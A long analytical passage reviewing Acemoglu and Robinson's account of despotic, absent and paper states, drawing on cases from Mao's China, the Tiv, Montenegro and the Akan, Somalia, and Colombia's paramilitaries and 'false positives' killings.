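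Better statistics would therefore have solved only part of the problem, because nobody could make Mao act on them. When he heard about Xinyang in 1960, he blamed landlords who had supposedly regained control. Inspectors from Beijing blamed local officials for disobeying orders, although those officials had carried them out. The authorities arrested several thousand people and killed hundreds, which must have made the survivors more cautious. Yang concludes that the system had no mechanism for correcting its errors.

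Electoral defeat, a free press or a court might each have interrupted this sequence, though for different reasons. A newspaper can report news that a frightened official would withhold, but it cannot force a ruler to change course unless readers can act on what they learn.

### The case for building the state first

The argument that the state has to come first is a serious one, because a people with no working government cannot simply wait until they are organised enough to control one. Samuel Huntington expected wide political participation without strong institutions to bring instability. He thought that such instability was difficult to escape once it had begun, and that countries which focused early on political organisation would modernise more easily.

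The political scientist Francis Fukuyama also put democracy last, but in Acemoglu and Robinson's summary, his successful sequence puts the rule of law before state capacity. This order is safer because a government that already obeys the law is less likely to abuse a strong administration. Brandenburg's history suggests it may not be safe enough. The Elector had to obtain consent for taxes there too, and the rule held only while he had no other way to raise money.

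*Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) offers a different argument, which does not depend on rulers having good intentions. Olson developed it after reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed people heavily but also suppressed roving bandits. Most people in Feng's territory seem to have preferred him to the bandits, although he robbed them continually and the bandits did so only occasionally.

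Olson argues that a roving bandit takes everything, because whatever he leaves will go to the next thief. People then have no reason to produce much. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out does better by taking only a share, because his victims will keep working and he can collect again every year. He also gains by paying for order, roads or irrigation, since he gets a share of whatever they add to income. Olson calls this stake in his subjects' income an "encompassing interest".

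The size of that interest determines how well he governs. Suppose the tax rate that brings in the most revenue is one third. The ruler will spend on public goods until his last dollar raises national income by three dollars, because he receives one of the three. Further spending would help the country but cost him money. He will also raise taxes until the last dollar he collects reduces national income by three dollars, because his share of that loss is one dollar.

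A democratic majority that controlled the same taxes and also earned a third of the country's income in the market would do better with a lower tax rate than the settled bandit's. At the bandit's rate, its last dollar of revenue would cost it two dollars, one in lost taxes and one in lost earnings. In Olson's account, the settled bandit is much better than anarchy but worse than a majority with a large stake in the economy. Olson did not think that all democracies meet this condition, because a small party or lobby may care very little about what its gains cost everybody else.

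The argument also depends on how long the ruler expects to last. A ruler who may fall within the year gains by seizing any asset worth more than a year's tax on it, and so becomes a roving bandit again. Even a secure ruler cannot make a fully believable promise to respect property, because no judge could hold him to it. Olson thought a strong dictator with unusually good policies could make a poor country grow extraordinarily fast, but only under one or two dictators.

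Even with these limits, the theory has trouble explaining the Great Leap. Mao had more control over China's output than almost any ruler in history and could expect to stay in power for years, yet his officials took the peasants' seed grain, which a bandit who planned to return would have left. In *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006), the economist Tyler Cowen doubts that rulers such as Stalin and Mao behaved like profit-maximisers. Some rulers want glory, military power or a new kind of society more than they want revenue. Even a ruler who wants only revenue needs accurate reports to know when his demands are destroying it.

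### What East Asia proves

The most impressive evidence for putting the state first comes from East Asia. South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore grew very quickly under authoritarian governments with capable administrations, and China has done so since the late 1970s. South Korea and Taiwan then became democracies, which is the order Huntington recommended. China's growth has continued under several successive leaders, whereas Olson argued that growth under dictatorship lasts for only one or two rulers.

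Acemoglu and Robinson accept that economies can grow under despotic states. They argue that this "extractive growth" cannot last, because a state without the cooperation of its people lacks legitimacy and cannot keep providing the rule of law. Their main example is the Soviet Union. But they don't say how long such growth can continue. Soviet growth lasted for decades, and China's has lasted for more than four. Rwanda's economy was still growing fast in the mid-2020s, ten years after they wrote. China and Rwanda may stall eventually, but an argument that allows for half a century of growth is of limited use to a government choosing a policy now.

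Acemoglu and Robinson's reply on the origins of good government is better. They complain that most scholars describe state-building purely as a project of elites, which is like explaining a market price by supply alone. In ancient Athens and early modern England, ordinary people helped build the state from early on, and its capacity grew together with their control over it. Their later paper also cites Anna Grzymala-Busse's work on countries that left communism. States there became more capable where parties competed, as in Hungary and Poland, than where one party dominated, as in Slovakia.

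Athens and England show that a country need not pass through despotism first, but Acemoglu and Robinson picked them as successes, so they are not evidence that every country can avoid it. The English case also depends on the starting date. Some historians they discuss trace England's strong local government back to the Anglo-Saxon state, and someone starting there could argue that the state came first.

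China provides a stronger argument against relying on a despotic state, though it concerns risk more than growth. The same party ruled in 1958 and 1978, and ordinary people had no more power to stop it in 1978 than in 1958. Its leaders chose a policy in 1958 that starved tens of millions, and reforms in 1978 that made the country far richer. Anyone who recommends building an unchecked state has to accept both possibilities, because the people living under it cannot choose between them.

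South Korea and Taiwan are harder for Acemoglu and Robinson to explain, because both democratised after decades of authoritarian rule. Acemoglu and Robinson predict that the longer a country stays despotic, the harder it is to stop being so, which is why they doubt that China will democratise smoothly. One possible answer is that students, workers and opposition politicians kept enough strength under those governments that neither state was fully despotic. This may well be right, but without evidence of how strong those groups were before the transition, the explanation is only inferred from the outcome it is meant to explain.

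## The absent Leviathan: order kept by norms without a state

Some peoples avoided despotism by never letting anyone become a ruler. When European powers divided Africa in the late 19th century, about a third of West Africans still lived without a state, and many of them farmed, traded and settled disputes by rules that everyone knew. Acemoglu and Robinson call this an absent Leviathan, but the term also covers places where a state has collapsed, and life there can be very different. The stateless Tiv of Nigeria had worked out over generations whom to trust and how to end a quarrel. A collapsed state leaves behind soldiers, weapons and a capital worth fighting over, often with no accepted way of doing what the state used to do.

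### How the Tiv cut down the powerful

The Tiv lived in villages of extended kin near the Benue river. Their elders mediated disputes but could not give orders. The anthropologists Paul and Laura Bohannan, who studied the Tiv from the mid-1940s, found that Tiv ideas about witchcraft were also ideas about power.

The Tiv word *tsav* means power, especially over other people. The Tiv believed it was a substance on the heart, which they could look for by opening a dead person's chest. Some people had it naturally, but a person could supposedly get more by eating human flesh. The plural, *mbatsav*, means both "powerful people" and a society of witches who rob graves. An influential man might be popular, but his neighbours always had to wonder whether he had gained his influence by eating human flesh.

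Colonial rule gave the Tiv much more to be suspicious about. Frederick Lugard, who governed Nigeria for Britain, wanted to rule through local chiefs. The Tiv had none with enough authority, so after 1914 his officials appointed some to keep order, collect taxes and find labour for roads and railways. In the summer of 1939 a movement called Nyambua brought most work and government in Tivland to a standstill. The movement had a shrine where a man called Kokwa sold charms against witches. Initiates received a fly whisk that could supposedly detect *tsav* gained by cannibalism, and they pointed it at the chiefs to accuse them. According to Acemoglu and Robinson, the accusation stripped a chief of the authority the British had given him.

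The Tiv evidently had ways of stopping ambitious men from gaining power. The Nyambua revolt against chiefs imposed by the British would not, on its own, explain why the Tiv had no state before colonial rule. But Akiga, a Tiv elder, told a colonial official that such movements went back to the time of the ancestors, and Paul Bohannan concluded that Nyambua was against authority in general rather than against the British. Laura Bohannan's fictionalised memoir also describes several chiefs who tried to gather power and failed.

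### Why not keep a useful ruler?

The Tiv could bring down any chief, but it would have been difficult for them to let a useful one govern and remove him only if he misbehaved. In their 2016 essay, Acemoglu and Robinson explain why by comparing the Tiv with the Athenians, who could vote to exile a citizen who became too powerful. The Athenians could hold that threat in reserve while their officials governed, but the Tiv could not do the same with witchcraft accusations, because they believed that somebody's *tsav* caused every death. People were always dying, so there was always a reason to suspect the powerful, including those who had behaved well.

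Witchcraft accusations also worked only while people thought of high rank as unnatural. If a ruler had lasted long enough for his position to seem normal, calling him a witch would probably have lost much of its force. His opponents would have needed another way to organise, but the Tiv had few associations that crossed family lines. The most likely ruler was the head of one clan, whose relatives would have supported him while the other clans were divided. Since the Tiv had few other ways to resist an established ruler, they may well have been right to stop rulers early.

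Acemoglu and Robinson infer this fear of losing control from what the Tiv did, and call it only the likely reason. The political scientist Jeffrey Herbst suggested a simpler explanation, that states were scarce in Africa because land was so thinly settled that building one was not worth the cost. Acemoglu and Robinson cite evidence against this. It also would not explain why the Tiv put so much effort into bringing down powerful men, even using a cult to do so, if building a state was not worthwhile anyway.

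The Tiv method did not work against a ruler who arrived from outside with an army, so it did not keep the British from building a state in Nigeria. It was also of little use for controlling that state after Nigerians took it over in 1960.

### Montenegro: constant war and no state

The clans of Montenegro resisted rulers from among their own people. Until the middle of the 19th century their only common leader was a bishop, the Vladika, who could not force a clan to do anything. They had no state even though they were almost continuously at war with the Ottoman Empire, and many scholars think war makes people accept taxes and central command.

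In the 1840s the Vladika Njegoš tried to set up a government with a senate, a guard and captains, and two clans, the Piperi and the Crmnica, revolted. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm found that the clansmen stood firm against their leader only when he tried to stop their feuds by force. Njegoš's nephew Danilo made himself the first secular prince in 1851. When he tried to raise taxes in 1853, the Piperi, the Kuči and the Bjelopavlići rebelled and declared themselves an independent state. A member of the Bjelopavlići assassinated him in 1860.

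Acemoglu and Robinson say that war with the Ottomans made Montenegro's clans coordinate more, but not enough to create a state. They say war had different results in Switzerland and Prussia mainly because both already had some kind of state for it to strengthen, while Montenegro had none. Another possible reason is that kinship already supplied Montenegro with fighters. The Great Elector of Brandenburg had to pay his soldiers, so he needed taxes and people to collect them, whereas a clan defending its own mountains could manage without either.

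Montenegro is better evidence that clans can resist a state than that they can do so indefinitely. Danilo's nephew Nicholas succeeded him, and in 1878 the European powers recognised Montenegro as independent. Acemoglu and Robinson date a real state there only to the 20th century, but even that means the clans resisted for just a few decades after the first serious attempts to build one. The clans also continued to feud, which was an incessant problem.

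### Justice under a tree

The Akan, a group of peoples in what is now Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire, seem to have kept better order. The French trader Joseph-Marie Bonnat reported that small villages heard cases in the first hours of the day. The elders sat under the shadiest tree, and much of the village came to listen and take sides. The loser usually paid in palm wine, which those present shared. The fine for a serious offence was a sheep and some gold dust. In the 1850s the British official Brodie Cruickshank wrote that goods were as safe on the region's roads as on the best roads in Europe, and that traders had reached every part of the region.

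Acemoglu and Robinson use the safe roads to show that norms can control violence without a state. But some of the safety probably came from a colonial court. A chapter summary in Cruickshank's own book, *Eighteen Years on the Gold Coast of Africa*, lists the "establishment of good order" alongside the British governor's severity, the reduced power of the chiefs and frequent appeals to the governor.

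Cruickshank also thought much less of village justice than Bonnat did. In 1853 The Spectator printed his account of a case among the Fante, one of the Akan peoples. A man called Quansah suspected his wife of adultery with Oboo, his cousin and the head of his family, and took the matter to the headmen, who drank throughout the hearing. They charged Quansah £12 15s in all, including ten shillings for sweeping the market-place, £6 15s for their time, and further sums for the chief, the rum, the followers, the criers and the man who weighed out the money. They then charged Oboo the same amount, though he protested his innocence.

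The headmen found no evidence against Oboo and acquitted him. By then Quansah had pawned his own labour to one of the judges to pay for the prosecution, and Oboo had pawned two nephews to pay for the defence. The reviewer remarked that lawsuits ruined people in England too, and that this one was at least over quickly. The comparison is partly fair, since English courts still jailed debtors in 1853, but they did not take debtors' relatives.

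### The cage of norms

Oboo could pawn his nephews because custom gave the head of a family that power. According to Cruickshank, a pawn was in practice a slave until somebody repaid the loan with 50% interest, and so were any children the pawn had in the meantime. The lender could apparently sell both the pawn and the children.

Acemoglu and Robinson explain how such a cage of norms forms using the work of Robert Rattray, a British official who began studying the Asante, one of the largest Akan groups, in 1924. Rattray recorded the proverb "If you have not a master, a beast will catch you." The beast was often a slave trader. A person alone was easy to capture, so people sought protection from a chief, an elder or a large family and accepted their authority in return. Rattray called this "voluntary servitude". Over time the arrangement became custom, and people obeyed because everyone else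 expected them to.

Having a protector did not always keep a person out of slavery. Bwanikwa, a Luba girl in what is now southern Congo, was enslaved when her father's head wife died. Custom required him to pay the dead woman's family three slaves, and he could find only two, so he gave them Bwanikwa, one of his four daughters, as the third. He asked her new master to be kind to her and promised to buy her back, but never managed to. Raiders had enslaved Goi, another Luba child. A missionary eventually bought him for a coloured handkerchief and told him that he was free. Goi did not want to be free, because he expected someone to catch him and sell him again.

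Danger explains only part of the cage of norms. Norms need people to interpret them, usually people who already have a little more influence. In most of the stateless African societies that Acemoglu and Robinson discuss, these were senior men, and the rules favoured them. Among the Pashtuns of Afghanistan and Pakistan, the customary code values hospitality and calls for revenge after an insult. It also keeps women mostly indoors, and a woman who goes out must be covered and accompanied by a male relative. Most of these rules seem to protect only the men who enforce them.

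Even the danger was partly caused by outsiders. Much of the violence in Africa came from people capturing others to sell, and many of the buyers were merchants from countries with strong states. The Asante might have needed masters less if there had been no market for slaves.

### How violent was life without a state?

A protector is worth more where life is more dangerous, so estimates of violence matter here. Steven Pinker's average of more than 500 violent deaths per 100,000 people a year draws on two centuries of anthropologists' studies and on the work of Lawrence Keeley. Acemoglu and Robinson calculate that at this rate a person has about a 25% chance of a violent death within fifty years. The chance is about 22% if each year's risk is applied only to people still alive.

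Much of this killing happened in wars. Carol Ember found that war was frequent among hunter-gatherers. *Toward the Evolution of a More Civil World*, which cites later work she co-wrote, reports even more frequent war in a broader set of societies. More than 70% of the societies that no outside power had pacified had war every year, and fewer than 10% had it rarely or never.

But a society can be very violent without going to war. The Gebusi of New Guinea killed almost 700 of every 100,000 people a year in the 1940s and 1950s, mostly in peacetime. They believed that witchcraft caused every death, even from illness, so each death set off a hunt for the person responsible. The Tiv used a similar belief about death to humble the powerful, so a custom that restrains rulers in one society may lead to the killing of many ordinary people in another.

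Several anthropologists think the general picture is much too violent, at least for nomadic foragers, who hunt, gather and move often. *Myths about hunter-gatherers redux* (2014) disputes the claim that these foragers are warlike, using 21 societies chosen by fixed criteria from a standard worldwide sample. In 2013, Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg counted 148 killings in 21 such societies. Most arose from personal quarrels rather than war, and nearly half occurred among one people, the Tiwi of Australia.

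*Hunter-Gatherers and Human Evolution* (Lee 2018) also separates nomadic foragers from other stateless peoples and criticises Pinker's sources. In earlier fieldwork among the !Kung of the Kalahari, Lee recorded 22 killings over fifty years in a population of about 1,500. That rate, about 29 per 100,000 a year, is roughly six times the American homicide rate but a small fraction of Pinker's average. With so few people, one more killing a year would have more than tripled the rate, so figures for any single small society are very uncertain.

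The two sides are partly describing different kinds of societies. Nomadic foragers own little worth stealing and can often end a quarrel by moving away, while gardeners and herders have land or animals to defend. The foragers are good evidence that people without a state need not live in constant war, but weak evidence about the Tiv or the Akan, who were farmers.

Contact with states could also have raised or lowered the figures. Colonial police suppressed some wars before anthropologists arrived, while guns and slave traders must have made others worse. So 500 may be a reasonable average for Pinker's 27 societies, but we can't assume it is the natural rate of killing wherever there is no state.

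### When a state collapses

Acemoglu and Robinson begin their account of statelessness with the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where people joke that all six constitutions since independence in 1960 have had the same Article 15: "Fend for yourself". As many as five million people died in the war of 1998 to 2003, many from hunger and disease. When *The Narrow Corridor* came out in 2019, rebels and warlords still controlled much of the Kivu region in the east.

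In January and February 2025, the M23, a rebel group with Rwandan support, captured Goma and Bukavu, the two largest cities in Kivu. It appointed its own governors and collected taxes. In December, days after the presidents of Congo and Rwanda signed a peace accord in Washington, it also took the city of Uvira. At the start of 2026 it still held Goma and Bukavu. The people of Goma therefore have a government, though they had no say in choosing it. In a place like this, the state may be absent only until a group with enough weapons sets up a small despotic one.

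Somalia had no working national government for years after rebels overthrew the dictator Siad Barre in 1991. Since 2012 it has had an internationally recognised federal government, which depends heavily on foreign troops and money. The Islamist group al-Shabaab taxes people and runs courts across much of the rural south and centre, and in 2025 it retook several towns it had lost to the army a few years before.

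Northern Somalia took a different path. Somaliland declared independence in 1991, and clan elders agreed at a 1993 conference in Borama on a government that gave elders their own chamber of parliament. Somaliland has since held competitive elections and changed presidents peacefully, although almost no country recognised it until Israel did in December 2025. This is a problem for the claim that kinship is a poor basis for controlling a state, because Somaliland's clans helped to build the state and kept a place in it from which to watch the rest of the government.

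Syria gives some idea of how dangerous a collapse can be. Acemoglu and Robinson report that as many as 500,000 people had died in its civil war, out of a population of about 18 million. Over the seven or so years to 2018, that is roughly 400 deaths per 100,000 people a year, not far below Pinker's average for societies that never had a state. But Assad's government did much of the killing itself. The army could still bomb large areas it had withdrawn from, so civilians there faced attacks from a state that no longer protected them.

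### The case for having no state

The anthropologist Pierre Clastres objected to describing stateless peoples by what they lack. In *Society Against the State* (1974), he argued that the Indigenous peoples of lowland South America deliberately prevented their chiefs from gaining power. A chief had to be generous and make speeches, which people often ignored. He could persuade but not command, and his followers left him if he tried. This is close to Acemoglu and Robinson's reading of the Tiv. They differ from Clastres mainly in that he thought these people were free, while they think a cage of norms confined them.

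The political scientist James Scott made a similar argument about the hills of Southeast Asia in *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009). In his account, many hill peoples were descended from people who had fled the valley kingdoms to escape taxes, forced labour and conscription. They grew root crops, which a tax collector cannot easily count or carry away, and moved their fields often. Critics reply that Scott infers these motives from the way people lived, and that some hill peoples took slaves themselves. Scott accepted that the argument no longer holds after about 1950, when roads and aircraft brought most of the hills within reach of the state.

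Leaving is a check on power that Acemoglu and Robinson's model omits. A chief whose followers can walk away has to treat them reasonably well, even if they have no assembly or court. This check works only if they have somewhere safe to go. The forest peoples Clastres described and the hill peoples Scott described often did, but an Asante who left his protector risked being captured by slave traders. This difference probably explains much of the disagreement about whether stateless people were free.

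The economist Peter Leeson used welfare data to argue that Somalis were better off after their state collapsed. *Better Off Stateless* (2007) compared Somalia in the last five years of Barre's rule with the years 2000 to 2005. Of 18 measures of welfare, 14 had improved, including life expectancy and infant mortality, while school enrolment and adult literacy had fallen. Leeson argued that Barre's state had robbed and killed Somalis while providing very little, and that they never had good government on offer. He did not claim that anarchy is better than good government. Mancur Olson thought a bandit who settles down is better than no ruler, but Barre ruled for two decades and Leeson's figures suggest that Somalis did better without him.

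The main weakness of the comparison is that it leaves out the ten years between the two periods, including the civil war and famine of the early 1990s, which killed perhaps a quarter of a million people. Better medicines and money from relatives abroad could also have improved health regardless of the government. Leeson does show that Somalis could keep trading and settling disputes through clan elders and customary law once the worst of the fighting was over, which many people would not have expected.

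### Was the cage worse than what replaced it?

Acemoglu and Robinson think people lack liberty both in the cage of norms and under a despotic state, which leaves open whether one is worse. Deaths are the easiest basis for a rough comparison. Yang Jisheng's estimate of 36 million deaths in China's famine is about 5.5% of the population at the time, equal to eleven years of killing at Pinker's average rate. Spread over half a century, those deaths come to about 110 per 100,000 people a year, well below Pinker's average but nearly four times Lee's rate for the !Kung. Stateless people also went hungry, and nobody has comparable figures for their famines. Still, a despotic state probably kills fewer people than a violent stateless society in most years, but may kill far more in its worst years.

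Domination is harder to measure, and the record is mixed. Acemoglu and Robinson point to Wyoming, which had vigilantes and hired gunmen in its early decades but gave women the vote in 1869, before anywhere else in the world. But Wyoming belonged to a country whose citizens could vote out their rulers, and few stateless peoples ever got a state like that. Not every stateless people oppressed women, either. Lee describes hunter-gatherers as sharing food and childcare, with considerable equality between the sexes.

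Most stateless peoples came under colonial rule, which could loosen the cage of norms or add to its restrictions. Cruickshank forced the Fante chief and headmen to give back the money they had taken from Oboo, which freed the two nephews. In Tivland, the same empire created chiefs where there had been none and had them collect taxes and supply labour.

Living under a state did not necessarily free Africans from the cage of norms either. The Asante built one of the most powerful kingdoms in precolonial Africa, but Acemoglu and Robinson say it rested on the older ties of protection and obedience. Rattray recorded the Asante's proverb about needing a master more than two hundred years after they first came under a king.

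## The paper Leviathan: formal authority without capacity

When colonial rule ended, local politicians took over the capitals, ministries and borders that Europeans had set up, and other governments treated these politicians as the rulers of everything inside those borders. Many of the new countries became what Acemoglu and Robinson call paper Leviathans. Such states can be weak at home without losing standing abroad. In January 2026 two of their examples, Colombia and Liberia, took seats on the United Nations Security Council, which decides where to send peacekeepers. UN peacekeepers had helped keep order in Liberia until 2018.

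Colonial history is part of the explanation. *The Narrow Corridor*, as summarised in Montobbio's *Estado, poder y libertad* (2020), argues that colonial governments introduced state institutions without giving the population any control over them, and left much of the governing to existing local powers. Few countries therefore inherited a merit-based civil service or independent courts. But Colombia has been independent for two centuries, so something else must have kept its state weak.

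A weak state can still be abusive, because hurting people takes much less organisation than serving them. One army patrol can burn a village, but running a school there takes a budget, a road, a payroll and somebody to check that the teacher turns up. Some of the abuse comes from the weakness itself, because a government that cannot check on its teachers usually cannot check on its soldiers either.

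### A private government beside the highway

In 1977 a Colombian farmer called Ramón Isaza gathered ten men with shotguns to fight the FARC, a communist guerrilla army moving into his area. Landowners and drug traffickers supported him. According to Acemoglu and Robinson, by 2000 he commanded six units and controlled about 15,000 square kilometres, half the area of Belgium.

Isaza's son-in-law ran one of these units, with 250 men in uniform. Its written laws applied to its own members as well as to civilians, and its tax collectors charged every landowner and business, including cocaine laboratories. It built hundreds of kilometres of roads, brought electricity to hamlets and paid for a clinic, several schools and a bullring. It also had a hymn and a radio station. The unit operated beside the main road between Bogotá and Medellín, Colombia's two largest cities. Isaza later told a magistrate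 that his men had provided security at elections in small towns that had no police.

Isaza's men managed to tax and build roads in the same mountainous terrain that people often blame for the weakness of Colombia's state. The Andes split the country into poorly connected regions, and governing one valley is easier than governing a country, but their success suggests that the national government could have done much more there if its leaders had wanted to.

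Colombia's national state had never had many employees. Acemoglu, García-Jimeno and Robinson (2015), in *State Capacity and Economic Development*, report that Colombia had 4,500 public employees in 1870, about one for every 600 inhabitants, while the United States had about one for every 90. As late as 1970, the Colombian government collected only about 5% of national income in tax. By the time of the 2016 essay, the share was around 14%.

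### Power withheld from below

Acemoglu and Robinson give two explanations for this weakness. One, which resembles their account of the Tiv, is that Colombians have withheld power from the central government since independence because they feared they could not control it. They describe this reluctance as coming "from the bottom".

In 1863 a convention at Rionegro wrote a constitution for a very loose federation. Many politicians feared that one region, perhaps Cundinamarca, around Bogotá, would use a strong national government to dominate the others, so they dismantled the national army and denied the national government any right to intervene in the states' affairs. Each state kept its own army. A law of 1867 went further, requiring the national government to observe "the strictest neutrality" if citizens of a state took up arms to overthrow its government.

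Congress repealed that law in 1880, but the national government did not attempt to monopolise force until after the War of a Thousand Days, a civil war that ended in the early 1900s. Rebellion remained a fairly minor crime, punishable by six months to four years in prison under the penal code of 1936 and three to six years under the code of 1980. When legislators debated a new land reform institute in 1961, the Conservative Álvaro Gómez Hurtado objected that it was too centralist for Colombia. Another opponent, Diego Tovar Concha, warned that they were about to create "a leviathan".

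These are odd examples of a society restraining its state. The politicians at Rionegro were powerful men, and many opponents of land reform stood to lose estates as well as regional autonomy. Much of this reluctance therefore came from regional elites who wanted to keep control of their provinces, rather than from society in Acemoglu and Robinson's sense.

Everyday disobedience is better evidence about society at large. Colonial elites used the formula "I obey but do not comply" when Spain sent an order they did not mean to carry out. In Castilian law, this was originally a way to suspend a royal order and ask the king to reconsider. Acemoglu and Robinson think the formula expresses an antagonism to authority that still pervades Colombian society. In one example, lawyers at a leading firm set up shell companies so that multinationals and rich Colombians could get round the land laws and buy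 huge tracts in the eastern plains. A lawyer from the firm said on the radio that the law "is there to be interpreted".

Disregard for rules could result from weak enforcement as well as cause it. People who see their neighbours break a law without consequence have little reason to obey it. Fergusson, Molina and Robinson, in *The Weak State Trap*, think the influence runs both ways. They found that Colombians who sell their votes are often the same people who evade taxes, and that both practices are widely considered acceptable. Someone who gets no services from the state may prefer to evade taxes and sell their vote for a politician's favour. Politicians who win elections with favours then have little reason to build a better tax office.

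### What leaders gain from weakness

The second explanation is reluctance "from the top". The people who run a paper Leviathan could try to strengthen it, but they have reasons not to. In his lecture slides *Success and Failure of Nations*, Acemoglu (2012) argued that states are often weak because politics favours weakness, rather than because nobody can build a strong one.

One advantage is that a politician can buy a district's votes from the armed group that controls it for less than it would cost to compete for them. Acemoglu and Robinson tested this with Rafael Santos in *The Monopoly of Violence* (2013), using Colombian data from 1991 to 2006. They found that paramilitaries, private armies like Isaza's, substantially affected elections. The paramilitaries also tended to last longer where they delivered votes to presidential candidates with views close to their own. Colombian courts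 later convicted dozens of politicians of working with them.

Weak courts also make it easier to take land from people who cannot defend it, and weak tax collection leaves more money with the rich. In Colombia, the poorest tenth paid 4.5% of their income in tax, while the richest tenth paid 2.8%.

Less obviously, a weak state also helps elites by keeping people's demands local. Where the state provides few services, people ask for things like a bridge for their village, and a politician can satisfy or ignore each village separately. A national state that taxes everyone and runs schools everywhere gives people in different regions something to demand together. Acemoglu and Robinson developed this idea with Ragnar Torvik in *Political agenda effect and state centralization*. In their theory, elites may refuse to pool their power in a national state, even when it would help them against each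 other, because it would also strengthen the public.

Mancur Olson's settled bandit would build roads because he expects to profit from them for many years. A Colombian president, however, serves a four-year term and has to bargain with regional politicians who have power of their own, and a stronger state might well benefit the next president or the opposition. Acemoglu and Robinson note that Rwanda's rulers do not need cheap votes because they do not face real elections.

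The weakness of this explanation is that people may profit from a situation they did not create. The paramilitary evidence is useful because it links the politicians' gains to how long the armed groups survived, but even this evidence does not show that presidents deliberately spared the groups.

### Why one good town hall is not enough

A state can also stay weak without anybody wanting it to. Acemoglu and colleagues (2015) studied how much a Colombian municipality benefits from its neighbours' state capacity, which they measured by the presence of officials and offices such as health posts, notaries and tax offices.

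Rich towns can afford more offices, so comparing towns with many offices to towns with few would not show what the offices achieve. The paper therefore uses colonial differences in where the Spanish crown stationed officials and agencies and where its royal roads ran. Those roads have disappeared, but places near them were cheaper to govern and still tend to have a larger state presence. The method assumes that the old roads and offices affect prosperity today only through the state. This is debatable, because a royal road may also have given rise to a market town, although the paper controls for modern roads and includes many other checks.

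They then estimated what would happen if every municipality with less than the median state capacity rose to the median.

| Typical municipality (median) | Before other municipalities respond | After they respond |
|---|---|---|
| People in poverty | 3 points lower | 11 points lower |
| Homes with public utilities | 4 points higher | 10 points higher |
| Secondary school enrolment | 3 points higher | over 26 points higher |

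Spillovers between municipalities account for about half of the effect before anyone responds (43% in the main estimate), partly because gangs and diseases cross municipal boundaries and a judicial system may not be able to function in just one town. The gains after municipalities respond are much larger, because they build more capacity when their neighbours have more. Voters who see a working health post in the next town may start asking for their own.

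A mayor who counts only the benefits to his own town will therefore build too little state capacity, even if he is honest and his voters want a stronger state. A national government could solve this by investing in many places at once, but Colombia's was also weak.

### Land, killings and a new court

President Juan Manuel Santos signed the Victims' Law in June 2011. About 4.8 million Colombians had fled their homes during the conflict and left behind some 6 million hectares of land. The law set up a procedure to return millions of hectares within ten years. It was Santos's flagship policy, so its slow start is unusually good evidence of what the state could do.

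Acemoglu and Robinson take their figures from Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International. By June 2013 the new restitution office had received more than 43,500 claims and had begun to examine fewer than a fifth of them. Judges had ordered restitution in about 450, and just one family had returned to live on its land as a result. Hundreds of claimants had received threats. The law allowed the state to pay for their bodyguards, which was an admission that the police could not protect them. Only 1% of 17,000 accusations against people who had driven others off their land had led to a prosecution. By late 2014 a quarter of the restored land had gone to one person in the department of Meta. A Colombian foundation calculated that the office would need 529 years to process the existing claims at the current rate.

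A new office usually gets faster over time, so the 529 years is not a reliable forecast. But ten years were clearly not enough, and in 2021 Congress extended the law to 2031.

The "false positives" killings were worse than neglect. After Álvaro Uribe won the presidency in 2002 with a mandate to step up the war against the guerrillas, the government offered soldiers bonuses and holidays for killing them. Some soldiers murdered civilians instead, dressed the bodies as guerrillas and claimed the rewards. The government had no reliable way of identifying the dead. Much as with the harvest reports in Xinyang, superiors rewarded a number without checking it.

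Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues (2020), in *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives*, found more of these killings where courts were weaker, and where more of the brigades were led by colonels, who still had promotions to win. They found no clear improvement in security.

In 2016 Acemoglu and Robinson put the number of victims at possibly 3,000, but it now looks far higher. That year's peace deal between the government and the FARC provided for a court, the Special Jurisdiction for Peace, to try the worst crimes of the war. In 2021 the court counted at least 6,402 victims between 2002 and 2008. In November 2026 it raised its total for 1990 to 2016 from 7,837 to 7,961, according to El Espectador's *JEP eleva a 7.961 las víctimas de falsos positivos* (2026). Some of these killings predate Uribe's presidency, so the bonuses cannot have been the only cause.

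The court offers lighter penalties to people who admit what they did. Those who do so early perform work that benefits victims, under limits on their movement, while those who do so late can expect five to eight years of detention. El Espectador's *La JEP deja en firme sus dos primeras sentencias* (2026) reported that the court upheld its first two sentences on 1 July 2026. One was for the FARC's last leadership, over kidnappings, and the other was for former soldiers of La Popa, an army battalion. Radio Santa Fe's *JEP dicta sentencia contra excomandante del Batallón La Popa de Valledupar* (2026) reported that in October the court sentenced Juan Carlos Figueroa, a retired colonel who had commanded La Popa, to six years and three months in a special detention centre. Europa Press' *La JEP sentencia a cinco mandos del Ejército de Colombia* (2026) reported that in November the court gave restorative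 penalties to five army commanders over 35 victims.

Colombia's ability to convict its own colonels shows that the state's authority does not exist only on paper. Pressure from outside the government also helped. Mothers from Soacha, a poor town beside Bogotá, had campaigned since 2008 over the murder of their sons. But the restorative work costs money, and the court does not control the budget. Montes Arias (2026), in *Las sentencias de la JEP quedaron listas*, wrote that the incoming government of Abelardo de la Espriella would have to make the sentences a priority or leave them on paper.

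Progress in reducing violence has also been uneven. The FARC disarmed in 2017, but other groups moved into many of the areas it had left. In January 2025 fighting between the ELN, another guerrilla army, and FARC members who had rejected the peace deal drove more than 50,000 people from their homes in Catatumbo, near the Venezuelan border.

### Argentina: offices without work

The municipal study measured capacity by counting offices and officials. That is reasonable in Colombia, where many places had neither, but it would be misleading in Argentina, which has plenty of both. Argentina's governments collect close to 30% of national income in tax, about twice the figure Acemoglu and Robinson give for Colombia.

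Some people on Argentina's public payroll do not come to work. Argentines call them gnocchi, as Aaltonen and Eloranta mention in their book review, *ACEMOGLU, Daron; ROBINSON, James (2019), The Narrow Corridor*. People there customarily eat gnocchi on the 29th of the month, around the time these employees appear to collect their pay. Politicians give such jobs to supporters, who then have a strong reason to campaign for those politicians, since a rival might dismiss them. Since December 2023, President Javier Milei's government has cut tens of thousands of public jobs. The cuts save money, but they will improve the civil service only if staff are kept and hired on merit.

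Even the official statistics became unreliable. The government understated inflation for years, and in 2013 Argentina became the first country the International Monetary Fund censured for inaccurate data.

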